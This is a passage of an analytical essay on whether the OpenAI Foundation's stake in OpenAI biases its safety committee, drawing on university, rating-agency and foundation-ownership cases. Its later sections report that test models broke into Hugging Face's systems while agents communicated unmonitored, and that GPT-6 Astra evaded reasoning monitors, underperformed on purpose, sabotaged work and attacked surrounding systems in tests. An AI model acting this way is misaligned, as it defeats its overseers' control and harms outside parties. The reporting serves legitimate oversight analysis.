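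A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell its ordinary shares, and so to depend less on their price.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the University of Pennsylvania

Universities resemble the Foundation more than rating agencies do, because they are charities that sometimes own stock in companies whose products they test. In the best-known case, an 18-year-old named Jesse Gelsinger died. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood.

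In September 1999 Gelsinger joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where doctors infused his liver with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. The trial tested only the safety of the virus, so he did not expect to benefit directly. He died four days after the infusion, following a massive immune reaction.

James Wilson directed Penn's gene therapy institute and had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of Genovo and Penn owned 3.2 percent, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. Genovo also gave the institute more than $4 million a year.

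That funding may have mattered more to Penn than its shares did. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Penn's stake was worth about $1.4 million, roughly a third of what Genovo paid the institute each year. Penn may have hoped for much more when it acquired the shares, but they were never more than a small part of the university's wealth, whereas shares make up most of the Foundation's.

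Penn's conflict of interest committee had reviewed the arrangement in 1995. Its members asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. The draft minutes of one meeting also included the question of how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left it out. The committee allowed Wilson to keep his shares on condition that they were non-voting, and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board.

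These measures limited Wilson's power over Genovo but left both him and Penn with money at stake. The committee members' own university could also profit from the arrangement they were reviewing. Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) pointed out in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* that making James Wilson sell his shares would have reduced his personal conflict, but that Penn would probably have had an institutional conflict under any arrangement it approved. OpenAI had a similar problem after Altman left the safety committee.

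### What investigators found

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such trials, inspected the institute and shut down all its clinical trials in January 2000. Investigations and press reports revealed serious failures:

- Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough on the day of the infusion for him to qualify for the trial.
- Earlier participants had suffered liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have halted the trial, but they did not tell the FDA immediately.
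- The researchers did not promptly report that monkeys had become severely ill, and some had died, after higher doses of the virus.
- They changed the trial's protocol several times without notifying the FDA.

Penn's review board, the panel that protects people in research, was missing some of this information. The board had approved a consent form that mentioned the monkey deaths, and it had told the researchers not to change the form without permission. The version Gelsinger received did not mention the deaths. Fretwell Wilson concluded that the board seemed to have done everything right except check whether the researchers had followed its instructions.

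The failures therefore had at least one important cause besides the stake. Two federal bodies also approved the trial, one of them an advisory committee that voted 12 to 1 in favour, with four abstentions. Poor reporting was common elsewhere too. After Gelsinger's death, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received nearly 700 reports of adverse events in gene transfer trials, including deaths from before his.

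No investigator showed that Penn's equity changed a decision. Steinbrook states that there is "no evidence" linking the financial interests of Penn or Wilson to the death. Wilson said the prospect of financial gain played no role in clinical decisions. The Gelsinger family sued in September 2000 and settled two months later. Fretwell Wilson (2009), in *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, noted that no public court record of the mistakes exists. In 2005, without admitting the allegations, Penn paid the government $517,496 to settle claims that included false statements about the research.

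The lack of evidence doesn't show that the stake had no influence either, because proof would probably require a confession, as Fretwell Wilson observed. Jesse's father, Paul, did not think the researchers were bad men. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he blamed the financial conflicts for a "blindness" to the dangers. This fits the experiments on unconscious bias, but researchers who wanted to cure a fatal childhood disease could have overlooked the dangers without owning any shares.

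The stake still harmed Penn, because the university could not convincingly answer the charge that it had pursued the research for money. An outside panel that Penn appointed after the death advised that it might be unwise for a university to hold equity in its own clinical trials, even if the equity had "no practical effect whatsoever". The Foundation could face the same difficulty if a model the committee had approved caused serious harm. Without detailed records of its reasoning, the committee could not easily show that the endowment had not influenced its decision.

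### Rules on university stock

After the scandal, Penn barred clinical trial researchers from owning significant equity in a trial's sponsor unless there were compelling reasons. The office supporting its review boards also grew from 5 staff to 23 between 1998 and 2005. The new staff addressed the shortage of information and checking, which the investigators had documented much more clearly than any effect of the shares.

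Rules for institutions developed more slowly. The Association of American Medical Colleges published guidelines on institutional conflicts in 2002. In guidance issued in 2004, the US health department asked institutions to consider whether their financial interests might harm research participants. Neither document had the force of regulation.

In 2011 the department's inspector general reported on a survey of 250 research institutions that had received NIH grants, according to Mondaq's *OIG Releases Report on Conflicts of Interest Among NIH Grantee Institutions*. The inspector general found that no federal rule required institutions to identify, report or manage their own conflicts of interest, and recommended that the NIH introduce one. In April 2024 the inspector general's office marked that recommendation "Closed Unimplemented".

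Research on the effects of institutional stakes is also thin. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) found 48 relevant publications from 1998 to 2022. All acknowledged that institutional conflicts could cause harm, and 45 offered recommendations. Two-thirds counted as empirical, but few did anything other than present cases. The review excluded publications focused on review boards.

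The Gelsinger case shows how one institution handled a conflict of interest and later struggled to defend itself, but not how much difference a 3.2 percent stake in a company makes. A study could estimate that by comparing how review boards treated similar trials at universities with and without equity in the sponsor, much as Kedia and colleagues compared two ratings of the same bond.

### Whether the overseers had to ignore the money

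Few of these overseers had a legal duty to disregard their own gain, so their cases are a limited guide to how a committee bound by the mission-only rule would act. Moody's said it kept its analysts separate from its commercial side, but this was company policy. Penn had strong obligations to its patients, but its conflict committee was free to weigh the benefits of working with industry and decide it could manage the risks.

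A closer parallel is the Australian firm Slater & Gordon, which in 2007 became the first law firm in the world to list on a stock exchange. Its prospectus warned investors that its lawyers owed their primary duty to the courts and their next to their clients, and might have to act against shareholders' interests. Kedia and colleagues looked for a similar warning in Moody's prospectus and its first annual report after listing, and found none. They also found virtually no empirical research on how a listing affects professionals of this kind, so Slater & Gordon's warning shows that a listed firm can keep such a duty on paper, but not how well the duty works. The Gujarat audits suggest that it would work poorly unless someone checked the evidence.

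Regulators have sometimes preferred to separate oversight from ownership. In the 1980s Security Pacific, an American bank, proposed to buy the rating agency Duff & Phelps. The Federal Reserve objected that the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers, and ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings if the purchase went ahead. The Attorneys General instead left OpenAI's committee inside the charity that owns the stock, and relied on a duty to ignore that stock.

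## What foundation-owned companies show about patience and safety

The OpenAI Foundation has more in common with the foundations that control businesses such as Rolex, Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk than with Moody's, which answered to ordinary shareholders, or Penn, which held a small stake in a small company. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, so researchers there have been able to study how such owners behave.

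### The case for a patient owner

Many investors and executives have reasons to want profits soon. A fund manager may lose clients after a bad year, a founder's grandchildren may want to sell their shares, and executives may fear a takeover if the share price falls. A foundation has no heirs and no investors of its own to demand dividends. If it holds most of the votes, nobody can buy the company without its consent.

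*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) argues that foundations should be even more patient than families, because a foundation's charter typically makes owning the company its most important objective and no new generation can cash in. It also argues that a permanent owner can make more believable promises. For example, employees may be more loyal if they trust the company to keep them on when profits dip.

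The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion this year by launching a model early, but the launch will lead to a scandal that costs it $3 billion in five years. If the share price does not yet reflect that risk, an investor who plans to sell next year benefits from the launch and avoids the later loss. An owner that expects to hold its shares for decades has to consider both the gain and the loss.

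The Foundation looks patient by these standards, because it is safe from a takeover and hardly needs dividends.

Directors of Danish foundations also have little personal reason to hurry. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that these directors were 64 years old on average and earned a fixed fee of about $13,000 a year, with no stock options. Directors generally choose their own successors, and regulators can replace a director only for gross violations.

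Standard economic theory predicts that foundations will do badly as owners, because directors who cannot lose their seats or share in the profits have little incentive to keep managers efficient. But Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a clear purpose can partly substitute for shareholders by giving managers direction and motivating staff. If they are right, OpenAI's mission could discipline the company even where its investors would not.

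### How foundation-owned companies behave

Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt and lasted longer.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets financed by owners' money | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving beyond age 40 | 30% | 10% |
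| Companies alive at age 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The index combines nine measures, including investment, job cuts and the length of loans. The difference there was tiny, although it was statistically significant.

Foundation-owned companies are much larger than most, so the researchers also compared them with other large companies and with family businesses. The difference in debt shrank but remained. After adjusting for size and profits, the researchers found that foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family businesses to close or merge. Some of the advantages of foundation ownership may therefore come with any long-term owner.

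A foundation can be patient about returns but still lose patience with managers. Executives left foundation-owned companies less often, after adjusting for the number of executives in each company. But they were more likely to leave after the company made a loss than executives in family businesses were, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss relatives.

Results from Germany are less favourable. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies employed more people relative to their size than matched companies, but paid about the same wages and hired and fired in much the same way. They also financed themselves more cautiously and performed slightly worse financially.

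*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), the broadest recent study, examined 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020. It matched foundation-owned companies with family- and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry. Foundation-owned companies earned 12.1 percent on their assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10 percent for the others. They also seemed to cut fewer jobs during the financial crisis, but that result was statistically weak.

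These findings show that foundation-owned companies need not be inefficient. They offer less support for the hope that the OpenAI Foundation will accept lower profits for the sake of safety, because if foundation-owned companies earn as much as their competitors, there is little sign that their owners give up profit.

A stock market listing may also weaken an owner's patience. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than similar unlisted ones and invested less, which they attribute to pressure from outside shareholders. However, Hansmann and Thomsen found higher average profits among the listed companies in their Danish sample. These mixed findings make it hard to predict how a listing would affect OpenAI's owner.

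### Why successful companies have foundation owners

In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says the biggest surprise of the Danish research was that industrial foundations, which own businesses, last five times longer than other types of company. Selection probably explains part of this, because founders usually hand a company to a foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting it, and companies that fail in their first decade never get that far.

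The comparison between ages 30 and 60 accounts for early failures, and foundation-owned companies still did much better. But founders also choose which mature companies to hand over, so the comparison cannot remove every difference. Schröder and Thomsen point out that foundations in their sample had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, and that no founder could predict profits so far ahead. This makes selection less likely to explain the whole gap, though a founder could still pick a company with lasting strengths, such as a famous brand.

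In their 2026 law article *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg observe that most large foundation-owned companies have these strengths. Some sell well-known consumer goods, such as beer, watches and furniture, and others sell patented medicines that people need even in a recession. The companies' steady profits may be due as much to products like beer and insulin as to foundation ownership.

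OpenAI is a very different business. Thomsen and colleagues warned against forcing foundation ownership on every company, because it suits those that can pay for much of their own growth. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 alone. If a company needs money from impatient investors, they can set conditions or refuse to provide it, however patient its owner is. Eldar and Ørberg think this happened in 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive and then gave way to Microsoft's interests.

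The research also has a conflict of interest. Nine foundations that own companies, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped to fund the project behind the 2018 study of 394 companies. The article left this out, but a correction added it the following year (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019, *Corrigendum*). Schröder and Thomsen disclosed funding from similar foundations. The results rest largely on public accounts, so the funding isn't a reason to dismiss them, but researchers without such funding have done little work on the subject.

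### The distance between two boards

Hansmann and Thomsen wanted to know why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. In an earlier paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they called the separation between a foundation and the company it owns "managerial distance." In their 2018 study, they scored the foundations that owned 110 Danish companies on six features, including whether the two boards shared more than two directors and whether the foundation had its own office.

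Foundation-owned companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent on their assets, compared with 3.8 percent for those that shared three or more. Companies with one or two shared directors did best. Those with none did worse, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about them.

The researchers did not think separate boards explained the whole gap, since a profitable company can more easily afford outside directors and a second office. But they found some evidence that distance came before profits. Distance in 1998 predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, whereas higher profits in 1998 did not predict more distance later. When the researchers looked only at changes within each company, they found no significant effect, though the boards had changed too little to give them much to measure.

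Nine directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards, and seven of them would have to leave one or the other to match the most successful Danish pattern. Most of the Danish companies also shared a majority of their foundation's directors, but this overlap was associated with below-average results.

The Danish study measured success by profit, however, so a board more separate from the company might not be more cautious about safety. Hansmann and Thomsen argued that distance leads a foundation's directors to see decisions roughly as "profit-seeking outside owners" would. At OpenAI, separation could help directors notice bad management but also make them more aware of what a delay would cost the endowment.

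The other explanation they suggest is that directors identify with the role the founder gave them, which in Denmark usually means keeping his company successful. This is more encouraging for the Foundation's defenders, because if the OpenAI Foundation's directors identify as fully with its mission, distance from the company could make them stricter about safety. That supports appointing more nonprofit-only directors like Kolter and Christiano, provided they see their job as protecting the mission and not the endowment.

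Danish savings banks show the risk when neither condition holds. After a 1988 change in the law, 17 savings associations became companies, typically controlled by new foundations. No admired founder had set up these foundations, and the law required most of their directors to also sit on the bank's board. Only six of the 17 survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. In 2011, legislators removed the requirement that the boards overlap.

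The studies of survival and profit left out banks and other financial companies for ordinary reasons, such as differences in accounting and regulation. But excluding them also removed some of the clearest Danish failures to control risk. A bank's collapse can hurt depositors and taxpayers as well as its owners, so its risks resemble an AI company's more closely than a brewery's do.

### Whether patience extends to safety

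There is a theoretical reason to expect foundation-owned companies to be safer. In 1980 Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits have an advantage where customers cannot judge quality, as in hospitals and nursing homes. Managers who cannot keep the profits have less reason to save money in ways a patient would never notice. AI users are in a similar position because they cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities themselves.

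Schröder and Thomsen found some support for this theory. The financial advantage of foundation-owned companies was larger in the life sciences, where customers find it hard to assess a product. Perhaps customers trust these companies more. But higher profits cannot show whether the trust is deserved, and none of these studies counted product recalls, safety violations or accidents.

The closest evidence is about the environment and how companies treat people. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), Schröder and Thomsen compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher ratings for environmental, social and governance performance and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts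 their advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries.

Emissions are a useful comparison because most of the harm falls on people outside the company, as it would in an AI disaster. But the ratings cover many kinds of conduct, and a company with good climate policies can still sell a dangerous product. Schröder and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable as their competitors. Their owners may have been willing to give up profit for better conduct, but they may never have had to.

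Eldar and Ørberg describe two foundation-owned companies whose business is safety. Det Norske Veritas in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain certify ships and energy installations and set technical standards where regulation may be weak. Foundations control both companies and put their earnings into research and public safety. These cases show that a foundation can keep a company committed to safety, but both companies make money by selling safety, while the committee's hardest decisions arise when safety costs OpenAI money.

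### Servier and Mediator

The French drug maker Servier faced that choice. A nonprofit foundation governs the company, which has no outside shareholders. From 1976 to 2009, Servier sold Mediator, a diabetes drug for overweight patients that doctors also widely prescribed for weight loss. Mediator damaged some patients' heart valves, and experts have estimated that it caused several hundred to 2,000 deaths.

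In 1997 Servier withdrew two appetite suppressants related to Mediator after doctors linked drugs of this type to heart and lung disease, but it kept Mediator on the French market for another 12 years. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the company of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter, finding that it had known of the risks and failed to act. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2023 and added one for fraud. It raised the fine to more than €9 million and ordered Servier to repay over €400 million to health insurers.

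Having no outside investors was not enough to make Servier cautious. No shareholder was pressing it for quarterly profits, and it could have withdrawn the drug without fear of a takeover or a fall in its share price. An owner thinking decades ahead would also have had good reason to worry about lawsuits.

The case cannot show that foundations are worse owners than others. Investor-owned drug makers have had serious scandals too, and the Paris court also convicted France's medicines regulator for acting too slowly. Jacques Servier, the company's founder, led it until his death in 2014, so the foundation's influence is hard to separate from his. An independent foundation board might have behaved differently. The case is still relevant to OpenAI because it involves a company that kept selling a profitable product despite having evidence that it was dangerous.

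### Novo Nordisk's long wait and sudden change

Novo Nordisk shows how patient a foundation can be and when its patience ends. According to Variant's *AI Governance*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77 percent of the company's votes and 28 percent of its equity. That equity stake is close to the 26 percent that the OpenAI Foundation held after the restructuring, though the Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls a second large company.

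In the 1990s and 2000s, Novo Nordisk was losing ground in diabetes treatment while its competitors merged. Eldar and Ørberg describe how the foundation that controlled the company refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave the foundation much better off. Novo Nordisk kept working on a new type of drug, GLP-1, after Roche and Eli Lilly had abandoned similar projects because of severe side effects. That work eventually led to Ozempic and Wegovy and made Novo Nordisk Europe's largest pharmaceutical company.

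This is probably the best single example of a foundation waiting for a reward when other owners might not have. But the reward was profit, and Eldar and Ørberg think the foundation persisted mainly because it wanted more income in the long term. Its patience helped bring a difficult product to market, whereas the committee at OpenAI would need patience to keep a product off the market.

Two decades later the foundation acted much faster. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and May 2025 as Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs, and the company announced that its chief executive would leave. In October seven directors, including the chair, said they would leave too, after disagreeing with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became the company's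 chair.

The foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board because the company was falling behind a rival and the board had been slow to respond, even though net profit had risen by 21 percent in 2024, as Eldar and Ørberg note. The foundation was still a long-term investor. It kept its shares, and replacing the board may have been the right decision for the next 20 years. A long safety delay at OpenAI could put its owner in a similar position, with a rival gaining customers and the share price dropping.

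Sørensen's appointment also made the two boards less separate. In a crisis, a foundation may want closer control of its company, even though the Danish research suggests that some separation works better.

### The Hershey Trust's attempt to sell

Some foundations decide to sell their companies. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for children from poor families, has controlled the American chocolate maker Hershey for about a century. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company because the school depended too heavily on a single stock. Hershey's share price jumped by about a quarter on the news.

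Employees and local residents feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's Attorney General went to court to stop the sale of Hershey. A judge temporarily blocked it, and the trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. According to Hwang and Lund, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later argued that the state's intervention had reduced the value of the shares and kept the trust from diversifying sensibly. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was one event at one company, and that Hershey outperformed its industry over the surrounding four years.

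The trustees had put the school's financial security ahead of keeping the company, whoever was right about the price. The Wellcome Trust in Britain made the same choice and carried it through, selling the last of its shares in the drug company Wellcome to Glaxo in 1995. It now pays for medical research from a diversified portfolio.

These cases weaken the assumption that a foundation will own its company forever. A charity with nearly all its money in one company has a good reason to sell. The OpenAI Foundation could sell its stock and keep control, whereas the Hershey Trust would have lost control in a full sale. But while the foundation was preparing to sell, a costly veto would matter more to its finances than to those of an owner that never planned to sell.

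### Waiting for profit and giving it up

A patient owner gives more weight to future money than an impatient one does, so it loses less by waiting for money, though not by giving it up. Suppose one owner discounts future profits at 12 percent a year and a more patient one at 4 percent. The table shows what each would lose, in today's money, if a $1 billion profit were delayed or given up.

| What happens to the profit | Loss to the impatient owner | Loss to the patient owner |
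|---|---|---|
| Due today, it arrives a year late | $107 million | $38 million |
| Due today, it never arrives | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Due in ten years, it never arrives | $322 million | $676 million |

The patient owner minds a one-year delay about a third as much as the less patient owner does. But it loses just as much if the company gives up profit today, and about twice as much if the profit is ten years away. In the decision model, patience can reduce the cost of a delay (*L*) as the owner sees it, but it doesn't increase the weight the owner gives to harm suffered by other people (*H*).

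An owner's charitable purpose may strengthen its interest in profit. Hansmann and Thomsen expected foundations with a broad charitable purpose to press their companies harder for profit, because directors would see profits as a means of doing good. Schröder and Thomsen later found that companies owned by charitable foundations had higher profit margins than those owned by foundations that also support the founder's family.

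According to Eldar and Ørberg, whether a foundation waits for profits or gives them up depends on what it wants from its business. The Novo Nordisk Foundation wants income for its grants, so Novo Nordisk tries to maximise its long-term earnings much as its competitors do. Other nonprofits control a business so that the business itself will serve a social purpose. At Cafédirect, a British seller of fair-trade coffee, for example, a nonprofit can veto fundamental changes to the company's ethical commitments despite having little or no claim on its profits.

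OpenAI used to be Eldar and Ørberg's main example of a company whose nonprofit owner controlled it to advance the nonprofit's mission. They say the 2025 restructuring appears to have moved it towards the Novo Nordisk model, in which the charity's stake pays for its grants. But the Foundation kept its control and its veto over releases, so its ownership now serves both purposes.

The Danish research therefore only partly supports the Foundation's defenders. It makes it plausible that the Foundation would tolerate a delay of a few months if the company could earn the same money later. It gives much less reason to expect the Foundation to block a profitable model permanently or to insist on safeguards that permanently reduce the company's earnings. The same could apply to even a short delay if the company permanently lost customers.

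## How the committee has used its power

The charity made its most drastic decision in November 2023, before the committee existed, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board took him back five days later. The committee gained the authority to delay releases ten months after that. Its chair has since testified to two formal requests for a delay, but OpenAI's management announced the best-documented delays, which came in 2026.

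### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board said in 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More of its reasoning came out in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk sought to undo the restructuring. Helen Toner, a director in 2023, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Newsday reported. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

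Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Murati is right, an executive could get round a safety review with a false assurance. The committee now depends on the same kind of internal review for its evidence.

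The board's decision to remove Altman lasted less than a week. He returned after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Microsoft, a major investor, also pressed for his return. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that even Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, came to support his reinstatement because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

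Neither the employees nor Microsoft could outvote the board. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported testimony that Microsoft had a right to approve some transactions but no majority on the board. But the employees could quit and Microsoft could withdraw its funding, which would have left the board with little to control.

The nonprofit reportedly held only about 2 percent of the business at the time, so an overseer can give way under pressure without having a large endowment at stake. Money can't be ruled out as a motive, because the nonprofit also had a right to all profits above the caps, which a company without staff would never have earned. But Sutskever's concern was the company's survival. A director who believed that the mission depended on the company could have shared that concern even if the nonprofit had owned none of it.

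Selling the Foundation's stock would not protect the committee from this kind of pressure. The 2025 agreements offer only partial protection, because they secure the committee's legal authority but cannot stop employees from leaving or investors from refusing to put in more money. Tasha McCauley, another director in 2023, testified that she doubted the board had ever had meaningful oversight of the business, according to Piedmont Exedra.

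However, delaying a model is a much milder step than dismissing a chief executive. Employees who would leave over Altman's removal might accept a month's delay for better safeguards. The dismissal is therefore better evidence of how an extreme confrontation ends than of how the committee handles an ordinary release.

### Two formal requests for a delay

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in court on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions and requests for data had ended up delaying models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

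This is the only direct public evidence that the committee has held up releases, but Not For Private Gain still lacked information about when and why the committee had acted. Without the dates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two requests came before or after October 2025, when the charity's financial interest changed.

OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee, with Kolter as chair, in September 2024, so the two requests probably came between then and his testimony 20 months later. About 13 of those months fell before the restructuring. If each request was equally likely to come in any month, there is a 45 percent chance that both came before the restructuring and an 11 percent chance that both came after it. The dates are therefore too uncertain to show whether the committee became more lenient or stricter once the Foundation held its present stake.

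A delay in July 2025 is one possible example of the committee using its power. OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but Altman announced the week before that his team needed more time for safety tests. Aidan Clark of OpenAI explained that the company could not withdraw such a model after release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Altman presented the delay as the team's own decision, and it may not have involved the committee.

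If the committee did request that delay, the request would be weak evidence of how the committee acts when a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI was going to give the model away, so waiting would have cost it little revenue. It also had an unusually good reason to wait, because it could never recall the model once released. Even a committee biased by the charity's endowment could easily have requested the delay.

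The informal delays may have mattered more than the formal ones. A member who asks for more data doesn't have to declare the model unsafe, and management can fix a problem without anyone having to concede. A committee could influence many releases this way while rarely using its veto. But a request for data may delay a launch only until the data arrive, and it could be prompted by incomplete paperwork as easily as by serious doubt about safety.

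The lack of pushback may mean only that the delays did OpenAI little harm. After 2023, executives might also have wanted to avoid another public conflict with the charity's board. OpenAI had an interest in the jury hearing that the committee had used its powers, because Musk's lawsuit attacked its conversion to a for-profit business. OpenAI's interest is no reason to disbelieve Kolter, who was under oath, but the dates of the delays and the reasons for them would make his account easier to assess.

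### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Some warning signs dated from May. According to Not For Private Gain, employees had noticed that AI agents in separate tests were communicating with each other, but did not understand why it mattered. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved.

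OpenAI's staff made the decisions that led to the break-in, such as how to test the models, whether to supervise them and when to resume testing. The committee does its final review just before a launch, so it could have stepped in only if someone had alerted it earlier.

The committee's only publicly known role began after the break-in, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. What the committee had been told before then is unknown. If it knew about the warnings and let the tests continue, the incident casts doubt on its judgement, and protecting the endowment is one possible motive. If it did not know about them, the endowment cannot have influenced its response, and the failure was that it was not properly informed.

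Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Neither company answers to a charity endowed with its stock, so careless testing can be explained without the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. However, Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident to be arguably the most serious, so something particular to OpenAI may have made matters worse.

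After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security. The company said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The Foundation owns 22.3 percent of OpenAI, so its share would be at most about $3.3 million, which is trivial compared with its endowment. The new safeguards may cost far more over time, because OpenAI expected them to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent.

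The people who gather the committee's evidence were also changing. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In May, Kolter had said that the team was responsible for the Preparedness Framework and that about 200 people worked on safety (Lopatto and Field). If the Financial Times was right, the committee lost one of its main sources of evidence shortly before its hardest known release decision.

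### The release of GPT-6 Astra

That decision concerned Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, slowed its development, and suspended internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

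By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, but that the safeguards were now sufficient. It had already restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

OpenAI described all of this as its own work under its own framework. *Path to Astra* does not mention the committee, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. The committee's approval right makes it likely that its members reviewed the launch, but there is no public sign that they caused or lengthened the delay, or asked for a particular safeguard. On the available evidence, management decided to slow down and later judged that the model was ready.

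The company's tests gave the committee substantial reasons to approve the release. They compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests when users tried to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems when it had a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work | – | About half as many as Sol |

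OpenAI ran the second test without its usual production safeguards. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and it added monitoring that could stop the model if it appeared to exceed its instructions.

Other results gave the committee reasons to hesitate. OpenAI detects bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring.

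The Preparedness Framework did not settle whether this was good enough. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became Critical, but had rated Astra Critical and announced its upcoming release without doing so. The company was choosing its safeguards as it went along. The committee could have demanded more, since its veto does not depend on the framework. But without a written standard, it would have been easier for the committee to accept whatever management proposed. The professional auditors in the experiments were most open to influence in cases like this, where the rules gave no clear answer.

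OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which required more work than a rating of High. A company determined to avoid a delay could have argued for High. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, later found that the model could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network with safeguards off, and said that this supported the Critical rating. OpenAI's rating showed no sign of the pattern in Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit. But the company's staff tested and rated Astra, so the rating is better evidence about them than about the committee.

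The delay probably cost the Foundation little. Four weeks passed between the August announcement and the release. At the 12 percent discount rate used earlier, a four-week delay in all of the company's earnings would lower its value by about 0.8 percent, or about $1.6 billion on the March estimate of the Foundation's stock. The real loss was probably much smaller, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models.

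Competition also added little to the cost of the delay, because a company loses fewer customers by waiting when its closest rival is also cautious. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, though neither was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The shelved model and its successor

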